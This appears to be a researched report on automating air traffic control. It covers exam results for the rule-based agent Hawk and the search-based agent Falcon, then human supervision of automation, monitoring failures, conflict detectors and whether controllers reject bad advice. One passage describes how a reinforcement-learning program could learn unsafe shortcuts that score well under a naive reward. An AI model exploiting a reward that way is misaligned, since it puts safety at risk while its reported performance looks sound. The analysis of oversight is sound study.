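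As in the human course, candidates could practise on the 30 exercises but did not see the exam exercises in advance. Each exam consisted of three 30-minute runs. An instructor watched each run, graded several competencies on a four-step scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and explained the grades in writing. An assessor then judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory based on all three reports, and a candidate had to be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There was no fixed pass mark. A small isolated mistake would probably not fail a candidate, but a repeated one might.

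Two agents took the exam. Hawk uses a decision tree, a sequence of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. It might check whether two aircraft are converging, then whether a safe level is free between them, and then either use that level or turn one of the aircraft. Its developers wrote the rules after interviewing experts and studying the training material. Some rules keep aircraft safe, and others shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level.

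Falcon searches for a good plan instead. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of points, each with a level. An evolutionary algorithm produces many variations of the plan, scores them, and bases the next variations on the best ones. After many rounds, it should arrive at a safe, efficient plan that delivers each aircraft to the next sector as agreed.

| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
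|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

The January grades partly reflect how the developers built each agent. They made the agreed exit conditions a constraint in Falcon's search, and Falcon got a perfect score for coordination. But it tended to choose finely optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable methods that instructors teach. Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling in the individual runs, because Hawk's rules came from experts and its solutions looked more familiar.

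In Hawk's first attempt at coordination, three aircraft failed to reach their exit levels, and one missed by so much that it affected two sectors above. The assessor also found that Hawk made short-term plans without always accounting for the wider situation. Its developers then changed the rules so that it would detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August every aircraft left at the agreed level, and the assessor noted that Hawk was planning ahead.

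Some of this improvement may be specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises. Hawk may have retaken the same three after its developers had read detailed reports on its mistakes in them. Different exercises would better test how well the new rules work in other traffic.

In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS, offered another explanation for the poor first results. Cannon considered one agent's method sound but said that a lack of processing power had forced the team to limit how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. That could well explain weak planning, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the safety grades, because a program that looks further ahead may still choose a plan that depends on a later instruction.

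### Why Hawk failed on safety

Neither agent lost separation in the runs described in the assessors' published safety comments, but the assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not ensured separation. For Hawk, the assessor counted six such failures and one unsafe clearance. Hawk had apparently given that clearance before the headings needed to make it safe.

A program that just counted losses of separation would have given both agents full marks, but the instructors also penalised clearances that were safe only if nothing went wrong. The direct climb to 36,000 feet in the head-on example would be one such clearance.

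Requiring every clearance to ensure separation is difficult because the safest clearance often conflicts with the controller's other duties. A program that stops every climb well below crossing traffic will have to issue more instructions later, and may deliver aircraft to the next sector too low. Good controllers find a plan that is safe at every stage and also gets aircraft to their exit levels. By August 2025, Hawk could get aircraft to their exit levels, but could not yet reliably do so while keeping them safe at every stage.

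The lack of any loss of separation is also weak evidence for a statistical reason. An exam lasts 90 minutes in total. If a program caused two losses an hour on average, it would still get through 90 minutes without one about 5 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that a program causes fewer than one loss in 100,000 hours, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a loss. One sector would take 34 years to provide them, running day and night. (The exam packs many conflicts into a short time, so its hours are harder than ordinary ones, but the gap is far too wide for that to close it.)

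A digital twin could run those hours much faster, but the results would only be as reliable as the twin. Keane and colleagues set out what evidence would show that the twin is accurate enough for its intended uses, and do not yet claim to have met that standard. The twin reproduced the college's simulator well. In the three exam exercises, between 92 and 100 per cent of aircraft stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of their paths in that simulator, and staff checked the others by hand. The agents therefore faced much the same exam as human trainees, though this does not show that simulated aircraft behave like real ones.

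The grades also depend on instructors' judgement. To test how consistently instructors grade, Carvell and colleagues asked at least seven instructors to grade the same 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between two instructors' rankings of the runs was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.64.

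These two figures are almost the same measurement. For *m* instructors, the average Spearman correlation is approximately

(*m* × *W* − 1) / (*m* − 1),

which gives 0.58 for seven instructors and a *W* of 0.64. The second figure therefore adds little support to the first. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but "moderate" would be a fairer word. It was clearly better than chance, and the instructors were as consistent about machines as about people. One instructor's grade for one run could easily have been different. A safety failure that rests on several written examples is harder to put down to chance.

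### What the exam left out

Machine Basic Training covers only part of the course, which is only the first stage of a controller's training. Carvell and colleagues left out communication and human factors, two of the six competencies that instructors grade in human trainees. Human factors includes a trainee's attitude to training and ability to recover from mistakes.

The agents sent text commands from a fixed list rather than speaking to pilots, and the simulated aircraft received them correctly. The agents did not have to catch a pilot's misheard reply, explain an instruction or decide which of several callers to answer first. They could also instruct several aircraft at once, while a controller on the radio must speak to them in turn. If one exchange takes 10 seconds, the two head-on airliners move 2.5 nautical miles closer before the controller can call the second one. A plan that depends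 on two simultaneous turns is therefore safer in the simulator than over the radio. Data links would remove some of this difficulty, but controllers would still need another way to reach aircraft when a link failed.

Coordination was easier too. The exercises set the entry and exit agreements in advance, and the agents did not have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors to resolve conflicts. Hawk's satisfactory grade for coordination therefore means that it kept to agreements somebody else had made. Testers could also switch off the wind for an agent that couldn't handle it.

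These limits were reasonable for a first test, since the researchers wanted to focus on how agents separate aircraft. But passing all four competencies would not have shown that an agent could run a real sector, because human trainees need further training after this course before they are allowed to run one.

### The charge that researchers study too simple a task

Carvell and colleagues think that research on automated control has progressed slowly partly because academics simplify the task to suit their methods. A program may then do very well at a problem that controllers would hardly recognise. The researchers do not compare earlier studies one by one, so they have not shown how common such simplification is.

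The problem is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulator and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. The direct climb usually works, and when it does, it scores as well as the climb that stops at 33,000 feet if the score drops only when two aircraft lose separation. The program may even learn to avoid the stop, because stopping wastes fuel. If pilots in the simulator always respond on time, the program will never encounter the case in which the direct climb goes wrong, and more training would improve its score without teaching it to guard against late responses.

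De Rooij, Tisza and Borst's simulation had some of these features. It had no wind and no delays from pilots or the data link. These simplifications mattered little in a study of which flights controllers would hand over. They would make a poor test of the automation's safety, because they remove most of the uncertainty that ensured separation protects against.

Machine Basic Training partly addresses this criticism, since instructors can penalise a plan that only worked because nothing went wrong. It is still a simplified task, for the reasons above. Carvell and colleagues now want to turn the instructors' comments into numerical scores that programs could learn from, and the twin already includes an interface for reinforcement learning. A good score would have to penalise a clearance that was safe only by luck.

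The exam results are weak evidence of what AI in general can do. Both systems were prototypes. Hawk follows rules that people wrote, and Falcon uses an optimisation method much older than today's leading AI models. The exam accepts any program that can use the simulator's controls, so a large language model or a trained neural network could also take it, and either might do better than Hawk or fail in new ways. Hawk's grades show that one set of rules still fell short on ensured separation in August 2025, and that its developers could correct most of its other weaknesses within seven months.

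### The live trial has yet to report

Project Bluebird planned to go beyond exams in 2026. NATS originally described the project's aim as delivering the first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. The plan later became a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live data but has no influence on real aircraft. Karp and Iannotta wrote in the magazine *Aerospace America* that flight data would leave the control centre at Swanwick through a one-way connection. The agent would direct copies of the aircraft in the digital twin, and researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty.

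The team had already run a rehearsal with recorded traffic, in which an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers directed the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but the main benefit it described was controllers' advice on making the digital twin more realistic.

No published account shows that the live trial has taken place. In January 2026 Keane and colleagues described it as an aim, and the team was still building the twin's ability to receive live data. In June, NATS (2026) reported on a visit by other European providers, during which staff demonstrated Project Bluebird in the research laboratory. The report did not mention a live trial. Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers* gave 2026 as the project's final year, so little time remains for the trial.

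NATS used a platform based on the twin to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025 (NATS, 2026). NATS's *Project Bluebird* now describes a modest role for the agents, which may one day help and "potentially advise" controllers. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that regulators would rightly take a very long time to approve an autonomous controller, and that the team would turn to more realistic uses after the trial.

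Even a successful shadow trial could not fully test the agent's decisions, because real aircraft would not follow them. Suppose the agent turns an aircraft left while the real controller leaves it on course. The real aircraft flies straight on, and from that moment the agent is directing a simulated one. The researchers can see the result of the controller's decision, but they have to rely on the twin to predict the result of the agent's. The more the agent's decisions differ from the controller's, the more the comparison depends on the twin. The trial would show whether an agent can cope with the irregular timing and incomplete information of real traffic, but not how real pilots would respond to its instructions.

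## Do people notice and recover when automation fails?

If a provider put a program like Hawk in charge of a sector, a controller would have to catch its mistakes in time and correct them. Researchers have studied this problem in factories and cockpits for more than 40 years, and in simulated air traffic control since the 1990s.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants and takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what people expected. Designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

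Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of watching a machine do this, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

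The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, made up more of predictions and plans than of raw readings. A controller's picture might include the prediction that one aircraft will be clear of another in three minutes and can then climb. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time, and the task is likely to be harder than normal because the alarm probably means something unusual has happened.

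After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Bainbridge called monitoring an impossible task when the computer was chosen because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

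Automation therefore takes control away from operators, yet leaves them a job that only someone already controlling the process could do well. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Parts of the argument fit air traffic control better than others. The half-hour limit applies to displays where little happens, so it probably matters more on a quiet night than in the morning rush, when radar screens are busy. But when automation fails, aircraft in flight cannot stop the way a plant can often shut down.

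Researchers call this loss of awareness and skill the out-of-the-loop problem. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness* defines the problem as people who relied on automation doing a task less well after the automation fails than people who were doing the task by hand all along.

### What controllers miss when they only watch

In the 1990s American aviation planners were considering Free Flight, under which pilots would choose their own routes and eventually keep themselves apart from other aircraft. Controllers would mostly watch, and step in when necessary. Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, tested that role for the FAA. Controllers from several centres learned an invented sector, then worked four half-hour scenarios with moderate or heavy traffic, directing the aircraft in some and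 only monitoring them in others.

The researchers asked the controllers questions about the traffic and timed their answers, assuming that someone with a good picture of the traffic would answer quickly. Heavier traffic did not slow the controllers' answers when they were directing aircraft. They answered more slowly when they were monitoring, and heavy traffic then made them much slower. They also remembered the positions of fewer aircraft after monitoring, yet they believed their awareness was as good as when they were directing. This is a problem for any plan that relies on supervisors to say when they have lost track of the traffic.

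In 2001 Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman measured how early controllers noticed conflicts when they controlled traffic and when they only monitored it. In control, they had to find potential conflicts and resolve them by giving clearances, while in monitoring they only clicked a button when they saw a conflict. Moderate traffic averaged 11 aircraft and heavy traffic 17. The experiment's abstract lists 18 participants, but a later summary, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* (2026), gives 14.

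On average, controllers noticed a conflict 251 seconds ahead when controlling traffic and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring it. The whole difference came from heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed them by 118 seconds. In 118 seconds, two airliners flying toward each other at 450 knots each close the distance between them by about 29 nautical miles.

However, controllers did not miss significantly more conflicts when monitoring than when in control. In both roles they missed about 15 per cent in moderate traffic and 65 per cent in heavy traffic. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, because the aircraft were not following the usual routes, which made conflicts harder to spot. But they do show that controllers can miss conflicts even when they are in control. The average of 197 seconds is still enough time to turn an aircraft, so later detection reduces the margin for error but does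 not necessarily cause a loss of separation.

In both experiments, controllers monitored pilots who were keeping their own aircraft apart. Controllers might watch a machine more closely than they watched these pilots, or trust it more. Monitoring also ended when the controller noticed the conflict, so the results don't show how well a controller who had been monitoring would then direct the traffic.

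### When the conflict detector is wrong

Automated conflict detectors were one proposed remedy for late detection. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave such a tool to experienced controllers in simulated Free Flight. When it worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the tool was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

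Controllers may do worse with an unreliable tool because they stop searching the screen themselves once a tool does it for them. Metzger (2001), in *Automated decision aids in future air traffic management*, recorded controllers' eye movements and found that these could explain the worse performance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of similar experiments in many kinds of work, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automation for attention, as is usually the case for controllers.

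Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that controllers detected conflicts sooner and more often with reliable automation than by hand. Their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect, and weak evidence suggested that missed conflicts did more harm than false alarms. Controllers with the imperfect tool also felt more confident that they could manage without it. So people do notice that a tool is unreliable when it makes enough mistakes, but they would get no such warning from a tool that fails once in several years.

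None of this shows that conflict detectors make traffic less safe overall. They help with every conflict they find and do harm only when they miss one. Their net effect on safety depends on how often they miss conflicts and what controllers do when that happens.

### Three times the normal traffic

*Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance* (Prevot, Mercer and colleagues, 2011) describes a NASA test that came closer to supervised automation as its advocates imagine it. The test used a version of Heinz Erzberger's concept, with TSAFE as the backup for urgent conflicts. The software detected conflicts and sent most of its solutions directly to the aircraft. Controllers handled the conflicts it could not solve within set limits, routed flights around storms and kept arrivals on schedule.

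Six of the twelve controllers were current FAA managers still qualified on radar, and the other six had recently retired. They staffed eight high-altitude sectors, modelled on real airspace in the central United States, for three hours on each of four afternoons. Today these sectors may hold at most 18 aircraft. In the simulation they held between 19 and 29 on average, depending on the hour, and one sector reached 62.

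The scenarios would have produced 1,450 losses of separation if nobody had acted, and 42 occurred, or about 3 per cent, in traffic that the researchers thought people could not separate by hand. That is still one loss every 17 minutes across the eight sectors, which no real provider could accept. In eight of the 42, the aircraft stayed at least 4.5 nautical miles apart, just short of the 5-mile minimum, but the other 34 were more serious.

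Prevot and colleagues reviewed recordings of every loss to find its causes. Some had more than one.

| Cause | Losses | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|---|
| The software detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all | 27 | 64% |
| An emergency turn led to a new conflict | 10 | 24% |
| A planned solution was inadequate | 8 | 19% |
| The controller's and the software's solutions clashed | 5 | 12% |
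| The controller made an error of judgement | 5 | 12% |
| The person simulating the pilot made a mistake | 2 | 5% |

In the 27 cases at the top of the table, a controller was supervising the software and the aircraft still lost separation. The table can't show how good the controllers were as a backup, because it leaves out conflicts that the software missed but they caught in time. The researchers mostly blamed the automation. At least one aircraft was climbing or descending in 33 of the 42 losses, and such flights are the hardest to predict with software. Controllers seem to have sensed this, since 13 of 17 responses about which tasks they would rather do themselves included approving climbs and descents.

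Losses rose from 12 in the second hour to 20 in the third, although average traffic was about the same. Tiredness could explain the rise, but the numbers are small enough that it could be chance. After the third hour, controllers rated the operation "uncontrollable" a quarter of the time, compared with about 16 per cent earlier.

Their workload depended much more on storms and arrival schedules than on the number of aircraft. Some called the quiet periods "dull and boring" and said they never had to step in. Storms combined with heavy arrivals made the work intense. Bainbridge worried about supervisors in this position, who are bored for an hour and then suddenly busy.

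### How much safety does a supervisor add?

Suppose a machine misses 1 conflict in 1,000, and a controller catches 90 per cent of the conflicts it misses. Together they fail once in 10,000 conflicts. If long hours of monitoring lower the controller's catch rate to 50 per cent, they fail once in 2,000. The risk is now five times as high, even though the machine works exactly as before. In general, if the machine misses a fraction *m* of conflicts and the person catches a fraction *c* of those, the fraction that both miss is

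*m* × (1 − *c*).

These numbers are invented, and we cannot estimate *c* from the NASA losses. But the formula shows why a better machine may not make the sector safer. Suppose engineers improve the machine until it misses only 1 conflict in 5,000, but the controller then sees so few mistakes that the catch rate drops from 90 to 50 per cent. The pair still misses 1 conflict in 10,000, as before.

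This effect has a limit, since a supervisor's catch rate cannot fall below zero. A machine that missed only 1 conflict in 100,000 would be safer than the original pair even if its supervisor caught none of the misses. That argument works only if engineers can show that the machine is that good and that the supervisor does not make things worse. In the NASA simulation, five losses involved a controller and the software trying to solve the same problem in incompatible ways.

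A more serious problem with the calculation is that the catch rate has to describe the conflicts the machine missed, which a person may also find unusually hard. Suppose half of the machine's misses come from programming errors, and an alert controller catches 90 per cent of them. The other half happen because the radar reports an aircraft at the wrong height. The controller sees the same wrong height on the screen and catches only 10 per cent. The overall catch rate is then 50 per cent, and the pair fails once in 2,000 conflicts even though the controller never stopped paying attention. If every miss came from bad data that also misled the controller completely, the pair would fail once in 1,000 conflicts, as often as the machine alone.

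A display can create the same problem. The NASA controllers could work with 60 aircraft because the screen used colours and extra labels to highlight the few that needed attention. When the software failed to detect a conflict, the screen did not highlight the two aircraft involved, so the display made the conflict harder to notice.

### Could people take the traffic back?

Even an alert supervisor might be unable to take over a sector as full as NASA's. Prevot and colleagues thought controllers clearly could not keep track of each aircraft at more than twice today's traffic. Each of their heavier scenarios had 400 potential losses of separation across eight sectors over three hours. If all the software had stopped, each controller would have had to find a new one among dozens of aircraft every 3.6 minutes on average.

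Stopping more aircraft from entering a sector would reduce its traffic only gradually. If a sector held 62 aircraft that each took 20 minutes to cross it, and they left at a steady rate with no more coming in, the number would take about 14 minutes to fall to 18. Meanwhile, the controller would have to keep them apart, probably without the mental picture that Bainbridge's operators took 15 minutes or more to build. The neighbouring sectors would have to hold the aircraft that could not enter, and those sectors might have lost the same software.

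The American communications failure of 13 November 2026 is an example of a reduced operation with people already in control. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, the FAA stopped departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and let them resume at 8:15 p.m. Its network had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that handle en route traffic and at several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began.

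The failure was in the network, not in software that makes decisions about aircraft. The FAA found that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed older equipment. Investigators were still looking at a router and recent installation work as possible causes. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reported that the outage came soon after the FAA began using its SMART planning tool, but that the tool's maker denied any link.

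Controllers brought the flights down safely using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. They were already directing those aircraft, and each sector had few enough for people to manage. A supervisor in one of NASA's crowded sectors would have had neither advantage. A ground stop doesn't affect aircraft already in flight.

This kind of outage could also affect both the software and the controller supervising it. Both need radar data to track aircraft and a working link to send them instructions. If the network that provides the data and the link fails, the controller is a poor backup for the software, and so is a second computer on the same network.

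### Ways to keep people ready

The simplest reply to Bainbridge's argument is for operators to practise. Bainbridge suggested that they take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses. IFATCA's proposal that controllers rehearse automation failures follows the same reasoning, but its minimum is once a year instead of every shift.

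Practice can preserve skill, but it does not give a supervisor a current picture of the traffic when automation fails, and it would not teach anyone to separate 62 aircraft by hand. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's criticism to the usual remedies, including training, procedures and better design, which can add to the problem they are meant to solve. For example, an annual exercise might persuade managers that controllers could cope with a failure in much heavier traffic than the exercise included.

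Adaptive automation aims to keep people involved by taking on more tasks when the controller is busy and handing them back when traffic is light. Some early studies that Bainbridge reviewed support the idea. People controlled a simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator.

In air traffic control experiments by Willems and Truitt and by Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), monitoring did the most harm when traffic was heavy. If software took over the search for conflicts whenever traffic built up, the controller would lose track of the traffic at the worst time. Automating routine radio work in those periods would probably be safer, because the controller would have more time to look for conflicts. People may also use such a system differently from how its designers intend. Bainbridge cited a study in which people left most of the work to the computer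 when they had little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

Maastricht plans to take another approach with ARGOS, giving the machine all the work on routine flights instead of some of the work on every flight. De Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, links poor awareness, fading skills and sudden peaks in workload to raising the level of automation for all flights at once. Most of the Maastricht controllers in the simulations rejected a plan to give the machine whole sectors, preferring to divide flights by how those flights interact with one another. De Rooij also found that the machine needs to follow the same agreements between sectors as the controllers and be able to give the same instructions. Otherwise it is more likely to create conflicts between its flights and theirs.

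This division gives controllers daily practice on difficult traffic, but if the machine fails, they must take over the flights they have been following least closely. The arrangement is therefore safest when the machine's flights are few enough, or far enough apart, for the controller to handle them as well.

Engineers can also change how the machine fails. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", rather than lose performance gradually as engineers often want. A system that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the operator has no time left to respond.

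Both aims are possible if the machine gives up its work in stages and announces each one. If its wind data became unreliable, for example, it could alert the controller, leave more space between aircraft and stop accepting new ones. It would hand back control only after the traffic had thinned out. This works only for faults the machine can detect. If it missed a conflict, as happened in some of the NASA losses, it would not warn the controller.

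When a conflict leaves people too little time to act, the backup has to be another machine, which can cause new problems. In the NASA simulation, TSAFE's emergency turns usually solved the immediate conflict but left the aircraft without a planned route. Controllers had to create a new route for each one, and ten of the losses involved a further conflict after such a turn. In response, the researchers added a function that finds a safe route back and a menu that shows controllers which levels are free.

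Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Conflicts between aircraft usually take minutes to develop, so air traffic providers could instead limit each sector to the traffic its controller could take over if the automation failed, although this would reduce capacity somewhat.

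## Do controllers accept good advice and reject bad advice?

A provider could have a machine suggest each clearance and leave the controller to accept or reject it. Controllers' organisations prefer this to letting the machine act while a controller stands by to take over. Having the machine advise makes traffic safer only if controllers can tell good advice from bad.

Controllers can err by rejecting good advice or by following unsafe advice. Suppose a machine makes 100 suggestions, and 5 are unsafe. A controller who accepts everything lets all 5 through. A suspicious controller who rejects 20 at random will, on average, reject 19 good suggestions and let 4 unsafe ones through. Controllers are a useful check only if they reject mostly unsafe suggestions, so the acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of their judgement.

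Researchers call the goal calibrated trust, which means relying on a tool as much as its reliability in the situation warrants. According to the National Research Council, this requires controllers to understand the automation and judge their own skill accurately. Trust can start too low. For example, many controllers distrusted automatic handovers between sectors at first, then accepted them as they saw their workload fall.

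No tool in daily use suggests clearances to controllers, so the evidence on advice comes from simulations. Conflict alerts, which controllers have used for decades, provide some evidence from real traffic.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Engineers have often assumed that controllers reject a machine's advice because the machine solves problems differently than they would. Westin's *Strategic Conformance* (2017) describes how MUFASA, a European project, tested this idea. Strategic conformance is the match between how a machine solves a problem and how its user would solve it.

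Building a machine that thinks like a particular controller is difficult, so Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst presented human solutions as a machine's advice. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years' experience, first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. About three weeks later they met the same conflicts again, with the map rotated and the entry and exit points renamed, and a supposed automated adviser proposed a solution to each. Half of the proposals replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half used a colleague's different but workable one. The controllers reported afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

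They accepted 192 of 256 replays of their own solutions (75.0 per cent) and 145 of 256 solutions from colleagues (56.6 per cent). They also responded about a second faster to their own. Familiar advice was therefore easier to accept, but the controllers still rejected their own solutions 64 times. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives 61 rejections, which barely changes the result.)

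Either prejudice against machines or ordinary inconsistency could explain those rejections. A controller might resolve a certain conflict by turning one aircraft behind the other 75 per cent of the time and in front of it the remaining 25 per cent. Two of this controller's solutions, picked at random, would differ 37.5 per cent of the time. A controller this inconsistent could reject a quarter of the replays without having any opinion about automation.

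In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers each solve the same conflict four times. Seven consistently turned one aircraft behind the other, four consistently turned one in front, and three did each twice. The controllers were less consistent in details such as which aircraft to turn and in which direction. The same controller can therefore look consistent or inconsistent, depending on how closely a researcher compares the solutions. Some of the "own" solutions in MUFASA may not have been what the controllers who produced them would normally do.

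The follow-up found little sign of bias against automation. Five experienced controllers received advice labelled as coming from either a colleague or automation, and they accepted 19 of 20 suggestions. In questionnaires they rated the "human" advice slightly safer, although the solutions were the same. The sample is far too small to rule out a bias, and the controllers accepted so much of the advice that acceptance rates could hardly have differed between the two labels.

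### Nobody planted a wrong answer

Every suggestion in the MUFASA experiments solved the conflict, and the researchers told the controllers so. The experiments could therefore measure how often controllers rejected workable advice, but not how often they would have followed an unsafe suggestion. The first mistake is usually less serious, because a controller with time to spare can use another solution.

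Some results are still worrying. Two participants in the follow-up agreed they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with, and one saw no reason to distrust the suggestions. In the Shannon experiment, controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0 per cent in light traffic. Westin suspects that people under time pressure stopped evaluating the advice too early. But busy controllers also have more to gain from any solution that works, so accepting more suggestions may have been sensible. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only when some of the advice is bad.

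Westin and colleagues cite an experiment outside aviation in which a diagnostic aid was wrong in a fifth of trials. One group of students usually followed its advice even when it was wrong. Students have less at stake and less expertise than controllers, but the experiment shows that people may accept advice indiscriminately even when errors are common.

The Shannon experiment also compared keeping a controller in the loop with keeping one on the loop. In the first arrangement, a suggestion took effect only if the controller approved it within 15 seconds. In the second, it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it. The researchers detected no difference between the two. Controllers typically answered within five or six seconds and seldom let the time run out, so the choice of rule rarely affected what happened. A tired or overloaded controller might let the time run out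 more often.

A proper test would mix unsafe suggestions with good ones and count how often controllers accept the unsafe ones and reject the good ones. Such a test is hard to make realistic. If 1 suggestion in 20 is unsafe, 512 suggestions include about 26 unsafe ones, enough for a rough estimate, but participants will soon become suspicious. If 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, as might be true of a good tool, most experiments of that size would include no unsafe suggestions.

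### Advice that learns a controller's habits

A later European project, MAHALO, replaced the replays with computer models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom produced usable data. The controllers first solved conflicts by hand. Several weeks later they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and suggested a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict.

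The suggestions came from three models. A "personal" model imitated the individual controller, a "group" model imitated the controllers collectively, and an "optimised" model was designed to keep aircraft apart with the least deviation from their routes, regardless of the controllers' habits. The researchers also varied how much explanation the screen showed. The simplest display showed only the suggested heading, the second added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, and the third also added a written explanation, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

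If personal advice were always more welcome, controllers would have agreed with it most in every scenario. They did not.

| Simulation | Passing distance in the optimised advice | Advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, over both others |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 nautical miles | No consistent preference; it varied with the display |
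| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimised |

The optimised advice came early in Italy and proposed small turns with a fairly tight margin, while in Sweden it came later and left much more space. The personal models were also weak. The team had too little data to train a model for each controller, so it built each one from patterns in that person's six attempts at a conflict, but most controllers had varied their choices. MAHALO was therefore a poor test of how controllers would respond to advice that really did match their habits.

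Westin and colleagues' results support the claim that controllers care how much space a solution leaves between aircraft, which is narrower than their conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The researchers split the controllers into two halves by how closely their usual passing distance matched that of the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario, with the fullest display, the half with the closer match typically left the suggested distance alone, while the other half typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

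These comparisons involve groups of only seven or nine people. There are also up to 84 possible comparisons across seven measures, three displays and four sets of runs, and about four would look significant by chance. Eleven were significant, mostly in the expected direction, so there is probably a real effect, though any single result could be due to chance.

If the space between aircraft matters most, a simple setting might provide much of the benefit expected from personalisation. A controller who likes aircraft to pass 8 miles apart could enter that distance, and the program would not have to infer it from past behaviour. Westin and colleagues suggest exploring adjustable settings of this kind.

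Advice that matches a controller's habits also carries a risk, because those habits can be wrong. A machine that copies them will make the same mistakes, so the controller is no longer an independent check. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, another MAHALO paper, sorts machines by whether they match the controller and whether the controller understands them. It nevertheless describes a machine that matches the controller as "doing the right thing". Westin warns that people can come to trust personalised systems regardless of how well they perform.

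### When most alerts are false

Conflict alerts give controllers a simpler decision because they only warn that two aircraft may come too close. Conflicts are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false warnings.

Suppose 1 pair of aircraft in 1,000 is in conflict. A detector flags 99 per cent of the pairs in conflict and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. Among 100,000 pairs, 100 are in conflict and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe pairs. Of the 1,098 alerts, only 99 are real, or about 9 per cent. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, expresses the same calculation:

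*P*(conflict, given an alert) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

Detecting the last 1 per cent of conflicts would hardly change this figure. Cutting false alarms to 0.1 per cent of safe pairs would raise it to about 50 per cent. But designers usually reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, so it misses more real conflicts. Because a missed conflict can kill people, designers tend to accept the false alarms.

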